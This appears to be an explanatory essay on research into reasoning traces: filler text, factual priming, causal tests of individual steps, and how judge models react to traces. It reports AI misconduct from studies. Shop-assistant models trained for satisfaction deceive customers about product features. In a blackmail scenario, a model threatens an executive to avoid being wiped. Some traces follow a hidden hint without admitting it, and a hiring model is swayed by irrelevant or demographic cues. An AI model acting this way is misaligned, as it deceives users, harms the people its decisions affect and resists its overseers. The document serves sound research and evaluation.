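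More filler is not always better. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

Older models did not benefit from filler, but newer ones do. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with it than when they answered directly, but leaves open whether larger models might. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 answered fairly easy competition maths problems without writing out any reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the experimenter put filler text, such as counting up from 1, before the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a related result in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require chaining three facts.

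These results show that text with no bearing on a question can improve the answer, but the effect depends on the text and the task. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared several kinds of filler in Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Every kind helped on a task that involved counting variables, but none helped on an arithmetic task. On four-digit multiplication, the model was right 90.6% of the time in one set-up. Fibonacci numbers improved its accuracy by 1.5%, but lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to nearly zero. The paper suggests that, besides any extra computation they allow, some fillers make the model behave as if it were doing a different kind of task.

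"Let me think." is therefore a rather safe filler, because it introduces no new subject, unlike a remark about Samos. The remark also differs from a list of fruits because it is a full sentence, so the multiplication result doesn't show that it would do harm. Filling the trace with true sentences on an unrelated subject would test this directly.

These tests also don't show that models write asides because filler helps, since the experimenters chose the filler in all of them. The effect can't explain why a model would write about Samos instead of restating the problem, because any sentence brings extra computation and restating the problem would help just as much.

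### Factual priming

If content made no difference, a list of facts would help no more than filler of the same length. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by extracting the facts from Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces. They used Gemini-2.5-Pro to list every concrete, self-contained fact in a trace. In further passes, they removed facts that only repeated the question and statements that presented either the correct answer or Flash's own answer as the solution. Most of the remaining facts would count as inserted claims.

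The model then answered again with the remaining facts. The list of facts either appeared in the prompt, with reasoning switched off, or replaced the trace, with reasoning switched on. Each condition had a control of similar length. The prompt control repeated "There is no factual information in the context.", and the trace control used "Let me think."

Both fact lists did considerably better than their controls on both question sets. They worked best when they replaced the reasoning trace, matching full reasoning on EntityQuestions with far less text. The control sentence in the prompt may not be quite neutral because it tells the model that it has no information to use, but this objection doesn't apply to the other control, "Let me think."

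A more serious worry is that the lists gave the answer away, because the filter kept facts that mentioned the answer as long as they didn't connect it to the question. The researchers also applied a stricter filter to the lists in the prompt, removing every fact that mentioned the answer. This reduced the benefit, but the lists still did considerably better than the control.

The clearest example is the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" The model incorrectly answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. When it could reason first, it listed ten kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The filter removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, because that statement gives the answer. The model still answered Birendra when it saw the rest of the list but did no reasoning of its own. When the experimenters replaced the list with filler of similar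 length, the model named the seventh king.

Naming the first nine kings helped the model recall the tenth, but a reader might consider those names relevant, because counting nine predecessors is part of establishing who came tenth. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* gives an example closer to an aside, in which recalling a band's early history in Manchester helps a model recall a different fact about the band. The early history could make that fact easier to recall even if it doesn't support it.

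Priming could explain why a model states facts related to the question, but not unrelated ones, such as a sentence about Greek islands when the question is about Nepal's kings. Even for related facts, it applies only when the model has a fact to recall. Samos is closely connected to Pythagoras, but mentioning it wouldn't help a model add 5, 12 and 13, because the sum requires no obscure fact.

The experiments also do not show how closely the facts must relate to the question. The controls contained repeated sentences, so nobody compared the list of the kings of Nepal with an equally long list of unrelated items, for example French rivers. If the rivers had helped as much, the benefit would have come from reading facts of any kind.

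### False facts and wrong answers

A model may prime itself with false facts. To measure how often such facts accompany wrong answers, Gekhman and colleagues collected 100 traces per question and had Gemini-2.5-Flash check each extracted fact with a web search. They discarded traces without facts and traces whose facts the search couldn't confirm or refute. They called a trace "clean" if all its facts were correct and "hallucinated" if at least one was false.

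| | Correct answers, clean traces | Correct answers, traces with a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

This comparison mixes easy and hard questions. An obscure question probably leads to more false facts and more wrong answers, even if the false facts don't affect the answer. The researchers therefore also compared traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten traces of each kind. They left out questions where both groups were always right or always wrong.

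For each remaining question, they plotted the success rate of the hallucinated traces against that of the clean ones and fitted a line. A slope of 1 through the origin would mean no difference. The slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If the SimpleQA-Verified line passes through the origin, a question with a 50% success rate in clean traces would have a 42% success rate in hallucinated ones. The gap is much smaller than in the pooled figures, particularly for EntityQuestions.

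Some of the remaining gap may be noise. A group can have as few as ten traces, so the success rate of its clean traces is only a rough estimate. That rate is on the horizontal axis, where errors make a fitted line flatter, so a slope somewhat below 1 could appear even if false facts made no difference.

Two traces for the same question can also differ in more than the truth of their facts. Suppose a model is looking for a novel's author and starts with the wrong novelist. That early mistake may cause it both to write something false about the novelist and to give the wrong answer. Changing one fact in a trace from true to false, while keeping everything else the same, would show whether the false fact itself affects the answer. The next section covers experiments of this kind, including a causal score for individual steps.

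The checking model was instructed to mark a claim as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so it probably mislabeled some obscure but true claims. The researchers checked 20 labels by hand and found all of them accurate, but that is a small sample.

Finally, they simulated keeping only certain traces. On SimpleQA-Verified, the expected accuracy was 27.9% for all traces, 30.2% for traces that recalled any facts, and 31.3% for traces whose facts were all correct. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. These are correlations again, but they suggest how training could come to favour traces that recall facts.

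### Training that checks only the answer

If traces with related facts end in correct answers more often, training that rewards correct answers will make those traces more likely. Irrelevant sentences in successful traces can also persist, as false facts did in Atmakuru and Goyal's models.

However, training has probably not taught models much about which facts help. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt slightly but consistently improved how four reasoning models did on questions they had to answer from memory. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B improved by 1.1% on one set of trivia questions and 1.3% on another. The phrase did not help the same models with maths problems. The paper's explanation is that developers have already trained them to reason well about maths, where a program can easily check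 the answers.

*Beyond Semantics* looks more directly at what this kind of training does to a trace. Natural-language steps are hard to verify, so the researchers chose a task where a program can check every step. They trained small models (about 380 million parameters each) from scratch to find a path through a maze of 30 by 30 squares. Before giving the path, the model had to write out a log of A*, a standard search method that explores the most promising squares first.

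Researchers trained models to solve mazes, then rewarded them only for correct paths. One model's accuracy on the type of maze it had trained on rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid search log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A second model, trained on another type of maze, also became more accurate, and its logs remained about as valid as before. So rewarding only the answer doesn't always make the trace less valid, but it does little to prevent that.

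In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the search logs so that each training maze came with the log of a different maze. The model learned to write a log unrelated to its problem and then give the right path. On the second type of maze, it solved 83.3%, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on correct logs and 10.0% for one trained without logs. When the researchers then rewarded correct paths, the model trained on shuffled logs reached 99.5%, but its logs remained irrelevant and none were valid.

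*Beyond Semantics* uses these results to question whether readers can rely on what a trace appears to mean. When the researchers shuffled only some of the logs, accuracy first dropped, then recovered as they shuffled more of them. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness in traces. They also speculate that a trace works like extra prompt text that happens to make a good answer more likely. If so, it need not be readable.

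One of several replies to this comes from the paper's follow-up with Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on ordinary text. On four of the five types of maze, fine-tuning it on shuffled logs worked no better than fine-tuning it on answers alone, and the fifth type was almost impossible for it either way. On one type, it reached 99.3% with correct logs and 76.6% with shuffled ones. The researchers suspect that Qwen3-8B had seen maze problems before, which would explain why it needed so little help. Even so, correct content clearly made a difference.

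*State over Tokens* (2025) accepts that the trace should not be read as an English explanation, but argues that its tokens store the state of a computation, since the model otherwise starts afresh with each new token. The trace is then more like private shorthand than padding. A sentence that looks irrelevant might record something the model uses later, though the paper's argument doesn't show that any particular sentence does.

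Gekhman and colleagues found that lists of facts about the subject of the question worked better than meaningless text of the same length, which is harder to reconcile with a strong form of the view that meaning is unimportant. *Beyond Semantics* makes a weaker claim that is compatible with this result, that intermediate text *need not* have an interpretable meaning. A log of maze squares is also very different from a sentence about the world. The shuffled logs show that a model can be trained to write irrelevant text and still answer well, but not how often ordinary training produces such text.

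### Training that rewards sounding informative

Developers also train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies and training makes the replies they prefer more probable. If raters like answers that sound knowledgeable, a model may learn to add facts whether or not they help.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a broader version of this problem. It uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to its truth. Two of the forms it measures, empty rhetoric (fluent text without substance) and paltering (using true statements to mislead), are close to irrelevant claims. It also measures vague qualifiers and unverified claims.

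In their main test, Liang and colleagues had two small Llama models act as shop assistants with product information that the customer couldn't see. They compared each model before and after training it for user satisfaction. When Llama-3-8b had no information on whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, it claimed the feature was present 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had been told the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

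To find out whether the model had become confused or merely careless about the truth, they defined a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model assigns to a statement when asked directly and whether it asserts that statement to the customer. An index near 1 means that the model's assertions have little to do with the probabilities it assigns. The index rose by 0.285 after training. Other tests supported this result, since the model could still identify the facts but reported them less reliably.

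All four forms became more common in the shop. Empty rhetoric rose by 39.8% and paltering by 57.8%, while the share of replies with the top satisfaction score rose by 48%. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the increases were only about 8 to 10%.

One exchange shows how true but irrelevant facts can mislead. A customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust and allergens. Before training, the model correctly recommended one at $302. After training, it recommended one at $268 and praised it for being corded and bagless, though the product information did not specify its filter type. Both points were true, but neither concerned the filter. They came from the product information, so they were not inserted claims.

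The model's earlier, correct reply added that HEPA filters capture 99.97% of particles as small as 0.3 microns, which nobody had asked about and which didn't bear on the choice between the products. So training for satisfaction can't be the only source of such claims, at least in this model.

Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each form harmed customers' purchases. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect before or after training, but paltering did, and its estimated harm nearly doubled after training. Padding may therefore be mostly a nuisance, while a true fact given in place of a needed one can lead to a bad decision.

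They also tested whether asking a model to reason before replying would help. Reasoning increased empty rhetoric and paltering, most clearly in GPT-4o-mini, where they rose by 20.9% and 11.5%. Unverified claims rose by 16.4% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell in two other models. Most models used fewer vague qualifiers. Reasoning did not significantly change the Bullshit Index in the two models where they checked it, but both already scored above 0.95, which left little room for an increase.

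These judgments are subjective. OpenAI's o3-mini did the labelling and matched the majority of ten human raters in 70 to 90% of cases, depending on the form. But the raters barely agreed with one another, with scores between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models are also old, and those in the training experiments are small.

Another limitation is that Liang and colleagues assessed replies, not reasoning traces. The same model writes both, so a style that raters reward in its replies could spread to its traces, but their experiments did not test this. One test would be to train a model on ratings of its replies alone and count the unrequested facts in its traces before and after.

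## Whether an inserted claim changes the answer

Gekhman and colleagues' audit linked false recalled facts to wrong answers but could not show that any one fact caused an error. Researchers can test a single claim's effect on the answer in three ways.

- **Delete or alter the claim**, leave the surrounding text alone, and ask for the answer. This can establish whether the answer depends on that sentence, given the text around it.
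- **Plant a claim** and let the model continue. This can establish how a model copes with a stray sentence, but the sentence is the experimenter's and not the model's.
- **Resample the trace.** The experimenter goes back to the point just before the claim, has the model write the rest many times, and compares these runs with runs that keep the claim. This can establish what difference the claim makes overall, including through the steps that follow it.

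Most of the experiments below used planted text or scored steps of every kind, so they are only indirect evidence about irrelevant inserted claims.

### Altering a step

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* scores each step of a trace by altering it. The researchers cut the trace off after the step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives after its full trace. They then alter the step and record the probability again. A large change means the answer depended on the step.

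This comparison would miss the effect of a step that duplicates another. In the perimeter problem, a model might calculate a hypotenuse of 13 and then check it against the triple 5, 12, 13. Altering the check would hardly change the answer, because the calculated 13 would still be there. The researchers therefore repeat the comparison with the earlier steps altered too. If the calculation now gives 15, an intact check may still lead the model to the right answer.

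Let y be the answer after the full trace. The two comparisons are

N = P(y | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y | earlier steps intact, step altered)

S = P(y | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(y | earlier steps altered, step altered)

N measures whether the step is necessary when the rest of the reasoning supports the answer. S measures whether the step is sufficient to push the model towards the answer when that support is weak. The True-Thinking Score is the average of their sizes:

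TTS = (|N| + |S|) / 2

The formula ignores signs because a step that pushes the model away from its answer has influence too.

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.92 when everything is intact and 0.90 when the step is altered. When the earlier steps are altered, the probability is 0.40 with the step intact and 0.36 with it altered. Then N is 0.02, S is 0.04, and the score is 0.03.

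The researchers treat steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored this low, as did over 30% of those written by Kimi-K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters. Larger models generally wrote fewer decorative steps, though not in strict order of size.

The cut-off of 0.005 may be too low. In a separate experiment, the researchers looked for a direction in a model's internal activations that separates the steps it uses from those it doesn't. Adding this direction to a step's activations could make the model use a step it otherwise would not have used. But when they computed the direction from steps scoring below 0.03, it had almost no effect, which suggests that the model treats those steps much like steps that score zero. The step in the invented example is at this boundary. On a set of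 harder problems, 0.03 was also about the average score for one small model, and only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3.

Most decorative steps were calculations, and some were checks. In one trace, the model calculated that the side of an octagon was about 4.14 inches, wrote "Wait", and recalculated it with more decimal places. Every step of the recalculation scored below 0.005. These steps are directly relevant to the answer, so the shares above count steps that had little effect on the answer, not irrelevant steps.

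Two steps may each score low because the model can use either one in place of the other, so their low scores don't show that it could do without both. Deleting many low-scoring steps together is a better test. Nemotron3-Super-120B, an open Nvidia model, kept most of its accuracy on MATH when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones.

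They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of its own traces with the lower-scoring half removed. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, and its average trace shrank from 732 tokens to 488. That is a cut of one third, although the paper's text gives it as 66%. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the traces became a fifth shorter and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

### Claims without numbers

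The score works better for arithmetic than for asides. To alter a step, the researchers shift its numbers by at most 3 in either direction, which is a serious error in a sum but barely changes an aside. If a trace about a loan mentions that the town hall dates from 1820, changing the date to 1822 wouldn't remove any effect the remark has, so the score would be close to zero even if the remark influences the answer.

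"Pythagoras came from Samos" contains no number to change, so the researchers delete the step instead. This tests whether the step's presence matters but not whether its content does. In earlier steps, they change only numbers, so sentences without numbers stay the same. If a trace mentions the mosque twice, deleting the second mention leaves the first in place in both comparisons, and the score could miss the subject's influence altogether.

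For questions of common sense, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite steps instead. One question asks where you would find magazines alongside many other printed works. The original step was that bookstores are designed to sell both books and periodicals, and GPT-5 replaced bookstores with train stations. The same method would work for most inserted claims, for example by changing Samos to Athens. The auditor does have to judge which part of the sentence to change, and might learn very little from changing the age of the mosque instead of the building itself.

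### Planting irrelevant text

In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), Zhou, Tao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, now a very old model, three solved problems followed by a new one. The solved problems had correct answers, but the researchers had inserted irrelevant facts into the reasoning. For example, the working for a sum in base 9 included a list of the Earth's five oceans, and a puzzle about family relationships mentioned that mitochondrial DNA comes from the mother.

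With clean examples, the model solved 46.4% of the base-9 sums. Accuracy fell to 39.3% with about two stray facts per example and to 26.6% with about six. False steps reduced it more, to 6.0% with six per example. Accuracy on the family puzzles fell much less, from 45.7% to 41.4% at the highest number of stray facts. But these sentences were in the prompt's examples, which the model was supposed to imitate, and not in its own reasoning.

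*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* moves the test into the model's own trace. The researchers took traces from nine open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and cut each trace at one of five positions, from 10% to 90% of its length. At each position they made one of seven changes:

- added a correct step written by another model
- paraphrased the whole trace up to that point
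- filled the last step with random characters
- replaced the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- added a wrong step
- added a fabricated mathematical fact
- replaced the last step with the opening of a train of thought on another topic

The model that wrote the trace then continued it eight times. The researchers counted the model as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations ended in the correct answer. They used 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems, and generated about 2.9 million continuations in total.

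One problem is to find the two-digit number that, with a 5 written in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original (64). After an inserted paragraph about the US government's power to end slavery, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War" and went back to the problem. It rejected a false rule about multiplying by 9 just as quickly. But after an opening about bias in machine learning, it wrote about facial recognition for a few steps before noting that it had gone off track.

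Most models recovered almost completely from nearly every change. Changes near the start of a trace did more harm than later ones, and the smallest model did worst throughout. On the logic problems, for example, eight of the nine models answered between 94% and 99.8% of attempts correctly after one wrong step, compared with 63.4% for the smallest. After five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between each, the two best models still answered 99.1% correctly, compared with 45.6% for the smallest.

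Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the trace. When QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, continued disrupted traces from the smallest model, it recovered on 97.1% of problems. The smallest model recovered on only 67.1% when it continued disrupted traces from QwQ-32B.

Recovery made the traces longer. The planted Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning by 53% to 665%, depending on the model, not counting the paragraph itself. The fabricated fact added less, between 11% and 66% for eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote at least four times as much after every kind of change, even a correct step from another model, so its increases were probably a general reaction to an interrupted trace rather than to the planted content.

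### How doubt helps a model recover

The models often responded to planted text with doubt, using phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". The researchers had a language model read the 20 sentences after each change and label those suggesting that something in the earlier reasoning was wrong or irrelevant. In untouched traces, 15.3% of sentences received this label. The share rose after every kind of planted text, least after a correct step and most after irrelevant or misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. The labels agreed well with those of four human annotators, although half of the test sentences were variations on ten examples.

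Doubt was slightly more common in traces that ended in the right answer. That alone doesn't show that doubt helps, so the researchers also added the word "Wait" right after each change in the logic problems. Adding it after an unrelated opening near the start of the trace raised the models' recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points. The gain was only about 1 to 3 points after a Wikipedia paragraph and about 1 point or less after a fabricated fact. The models may have had little room to improve in those cases, because they already questioned such text unprompted.

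Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The rewritten traces kept their content but lost much of their hedging, with only 6.8% of sentences expressing doubt. The models continued in the same assertive style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their sentences. Seven of the nine models wrote shorter traces than before, and paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the false fact and the wrong step.

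The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to the loss of expressed doubt. This is plausible, and adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase recovered 3 points. But the paraphrase changed all the wording, and in a check of 100 traces per subject, GPT-5.1 judged that between 2% and 8% no longer contained equivalent reasoning. Removing only the hedges would be a cleaner test. If the explanation is right, the confident wording of an inserted claim could itself affect the answer, because a model that has just written several assertive sentences may be less likely to question the next one.

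### Why recovery on solved problems says little about decisions

The experimenters used only problems that all nine models had already solved. This was reasonable because any new error was then likely to come from the planted text. But it also means the tests measure how well a model returns to an answer it can reliably find. A mistake in such a problem tends to produce a contradiction, and the model can go back to the question and start again.

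In a discretionary decision, the model has no correct answer to return to after an inserted claim. If a model would approve a loan on 60 attempts out of 100, neither approval nor refusal would contradict the application, so even a slight influence from the claim could change the result without producing any step that looks wrong. The experiments did not test such decisions.

The planted text was also easy to recognise as not the model's own. A paragraph about slavery in the middle of an algebra problem stands out far more than a remark about Northgate in a trace about an applicant who lives there. The model's own asides follow from what it has just written, so it has less reason to write "wait" after them.

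### Resampling from a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) have the model write the alternative sentences itself, which avoids inserting text from another source. For each sentence in a trace, they generate 100 continuations that keep the sentence and 100 that start just before it, so the model writes something else in its place. They then compare the final answers from the two sets.

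The new sentence often means the same as the old one, which would make an important sentence look idle. They therefore discard continuations where the replacement is too similar in meaning, as judged by a program that turns sentences into numerical vectors and compares them. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log[P(a) / Q(a)]

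where P(a) is the share of answer a without the sentence and Q(a) is its share with it. The value is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the answers and grows as they move apart.

One of their examples shows why asking for an immediate answer can mislead. The model is asked how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has when written in binary. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In its thirteenth sentence, it decides to convert the number to decimal, which eventually leads to the correct answer, 19. Resampling shows a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence, but asking for an immediate answer doesn't reveal it because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

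The True-Thinking Score relies on immediate answers, so it probably also misses delayed effects. For example, an inserted remark about Northgate might not change the decision at once but might lead the model to spend its next five sentences on the district.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter model, two for each of ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. This gives some reason to expect that most irrelevant facts have little effect. However, the recalled facts in these traces were mainly formulas and details of the problem, and ten maths problems are a narrow sample.

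### A resampling test of the loan decision

Suppose the bank receives a second, more borderline application from Northgate. The model's trace again includes the remark that the district grew up around the city's oldest mosque. An auditor generates 100 runs in which the model writes a different sentence at that point, and 100 runs that keep the remark. The model approves the loan in 62 of the runs without the remark and 60 of the runs with it.

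The difference is 2 percentage points. With n runs in each group and approval rates p₁ and p₂, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

which here runs from about −12 to +16 points. Now suppose that the model had approved only 41 of the runs with the remark. The difference would be 21 points, with an interval from about 7 to 35. This would be good evidence that the remark lowers the chance of approval in this trace, though it wouldn't show how.

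The first result does not prove that the remark has no effect, because the interval includes an effect of 16 points, which would matter a great deal to applicants. The auditor would need about 2,000 runs in each group to narrow the margin to 3 points either way. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average, if the remark leads the model to decline in some runs and approve in others.

Some problems would remain even with more runs. In some runs without the remark, the model may mention the mosque a few sentences later, so both groups would include it. Another sentence, such as one about the district's reputation, may also have the same effect as the remark. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own method, because removing one of several sufficient causes of a later step changes little. As with the first application, the test covers the remark but not the address.

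An auditor who tests every sentence in a trace risks false positives. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences. Even if no sentence in a trace of that length had any influence, about seven would produce a 95% interval that excludes zero. A striking result for one sentence out of many therefore needs a second test with new runs.

### Claims that come back

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) remove a sentence and resample the reasoning from that point. If the sentence's content reappears later, they resample from there too, and they repeat this until it no longer reappears. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then measure the sentence's importance using only runs in which nothing similar appears after the point of removal.

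One experiment used a scenario designed by Anthropic researchers, in which a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to have the model wiped. The experimenters collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four open models. When they replaced each sentence only once, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When they kept a sentence's content out of the trace entirely, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" usually disappeared after one to four rounds of replacement, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. In a yes-or-no decision near 60%, this would correspond to a shift of roughly 2 to 4 points.

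The stricter measure also has a weakness, because runs in which an idea never comes back may differ from the others in other ways. A run in which the model never again writes anything like a plan to blackmail is almost by definition a run without blackmail, so the measure itself partly guarantees a high score for planning sentences. The low score for sentences about survival is more informative, because a model could easily blackmail someone without mentioning survival.

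Influence can also be spread across many sentences, so that deleting any one would change little even though the trace as a whole biases the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and picked 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added each trace, one sentence at a time, to a prompt without the hint. The more of the trace they added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual.

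### The model's own sentences and planted ones

In the same study, Macar and colleagues compared planted sentences with the model's own, which helps to judge the earlier results on recovery. They inserted sentences that might deter blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. These were written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they had the model generate many next sentences at the point of insertion and used those that expressed the intended meaning.

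The sentences from elsewhere barely changed the rate of blackmail. The sentences generated on the spot had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model ignored 11.4% of them, compared with 24.5% of the handwritten sentences.

Inserting a sentence can therefore understate how much it matters when the model writes it unprompted, at least in decisions. The pattern did not hold for maths problems, where the model carried on unaffected after 32.3% of its own sentences and only 9.2% of the handwritten ones. All these sentences had an obvious bearing on what to do next, and nobody has shown that irrelevant facts have the same effect. Even so, the near-complete recovery from Wikipedia paragraphs in maths, science and logic is weak evidence that a model's own asides are harmless when it makes a decision about a person.

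### An off-topic sentence in a hiring decision

One experiment in *Thought Branches* comes close to testing the effect of an irrelevant claim. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. The researchers chose eight résumés on which the model's answers varied; on average, 46.3% of answers favoured an interview. For every version of each résumé, they generated 500 traces, restarted the model once from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. They measured a group's effect as the average change in the rate of "yes" answers after the model writes a sentence from that group.

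On one résumé, the sentence "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered the rate by 5.9 percentage points, the largest negative effect across all eight résumés. Being bilingual does not bear on whether someone can do an IT job, and if it mattered, one would expect it to help the candidate. Macar and colleagues report that information unrelated to the job often hurt candidates. The model also wrote the sentence more often when the candidate's name suggested a Black woman than a White man.

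The language skills were in the résumé, so this is not an inserted claim. But it is better evidence about asides than any of the planted paragraphs, because the model wrote the sentence itself while making a decision with no single correct answer. The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers selected the most extreme of many groups, which tends to exaggerate effects, and their tables give no margins of error. On the same résumé, "Hmm" lowered the rate by 1.4 points, and "The candidate is John Smith" lowered it on some résumés and raised it on another. Effects of 1 or 2 points may therefore be mostly noise, but the 5.9-point effect is much larger.

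## How human readers and judge models respond

An irrelevant claim in a reasoning trace can affect the person or judge model reading it, even when it doesn't change the answer. A judge model is a language model that grades answers or chooses between them. Researchers use judge models because human graders are slow and expensive.

An irrelevant fact may persuade readers by making the trace look learned. Someone who reads that Pythagoras came from Samos, for example, may assume that a model that knows this can also work out a perimeter. The fact may instead interrupt the argument and make readers suspect that something has gone wrong. So far, judge models have mostly reacted with suspicion, while some people have been easier to persuade. However, the two sets of experiments used very different irrelevant facts.

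### Judge models and natural traces

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), ten judge models checked answers to factual questions and maths problems. They saw either the answer alone or the answer with its trace. A judge replied "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so "uncertain" may mean only that the judge had doubts.

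The table shows results for 500 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and 23.2% of them were correct.

| Judge | Accepted, answer only | Accepted, with trace | Verdict right, answer only | Verdict right, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 58.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 79.8% | 93.2% | 38.6% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
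| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% | 63.4% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 75.8% | 84.0% |

The small judges accepted many more answers once they saw the traces, and most of the additional ones were wrong. Qwen3-8B was judging its own work, but that can't fully explain the increase, because GLM4-Z1-32B, a model from another developer, nearly doubled its acceptance rate, from 32.2% to 63.6%.

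Claude Sonnet 4.5 made better use of the traces. After it read them, the wrong answers it accepted fell from 22.0% to 5.8% of all answers. But it also became too strict, rejecting 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%.

A trace about the girl in Green Day's video for "21 Guns" misled the weaker judges. Qwen3-8B placed the song on the wrong album, *American Idiot*, and named Amanda Kessel instead of Lisa Stelly. The album wouldn't identify who appeared in the video, so the claim looks more like an irrelevant false insertion than an early mistake on which the rest of the reasoning builds, which is how Tu and colleagues treat it. A judge with accurate information about the band's albums could have taken the error as a warning about the trace. Nobody tested whether removing the sentence changed any verdict.

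Even the stronger judges accepted more answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 when they saw its reasoning traces. Only 46.4% of the answers were correct, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate rose from 52.8% to 91.6% and Claude's from 48.8% to 69.8%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well organised even when they lead to a wrong answer. If so, Claude was strict with the Qwen3-8B traces partly because of their quality.

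### Planted facts about the Earth, water and bones

Natural traces differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of irrelevant claims, so Tu and colleagues also added the same short passage of true claims, irrelevant to the questions, to every trace. The claims were that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, that water freezes at 0 and boils at 100 degrees Celsius, that adults typically have 206 bones, and that the Pacific is the largest ocean and Everest the tallest mountain.

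The researchers placed the passage at the start or the end of the trace and tested six judges, not including Claude. The answers again came from Qwen3-8B, and the paper lists 44.8% of them as correct. The table shows the share of answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Answer only | Natural trace | Facts at the start | Facts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
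| Qwen3-14B | 62.8% | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

The passage at the start of the trace cancelled the trace's persuasive effect on Qwen3-8B, which accepted answers about as often as when it saw the answer alone. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell far below the answer-only level. Even if every answer it accepted was correct, it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones, although the passage had no bearing on whether an answer was right.

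For most judges, the passage did more harm when it came at the start. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader who meets an error early and distrusts everything after it. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly everything wherever the passage appeared. Llama3-8B's judgments hardly changed, and Qwen3-32B accepted slightly more answers when the passage came at the end.

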